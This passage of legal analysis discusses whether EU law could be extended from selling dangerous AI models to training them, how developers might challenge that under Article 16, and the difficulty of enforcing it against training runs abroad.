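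So far, EU law limits a developer's freedom to sell a dangerous model much more than its freedom to build one. If legislators extended the Act to training, developers would have a stronger complaint under Article 16, because the law would restrict what they did with their own machines as well as what they sold. They would probably still lose, unless the judges abandoned the lenient test they applied to Amazon. Enforcement would be a greater difficulty. The EU could stop a training run in France, but its main threat against one in Texas would be to keep the finished model out of Europe, which would have little effect on a developer that never planned to sell there.
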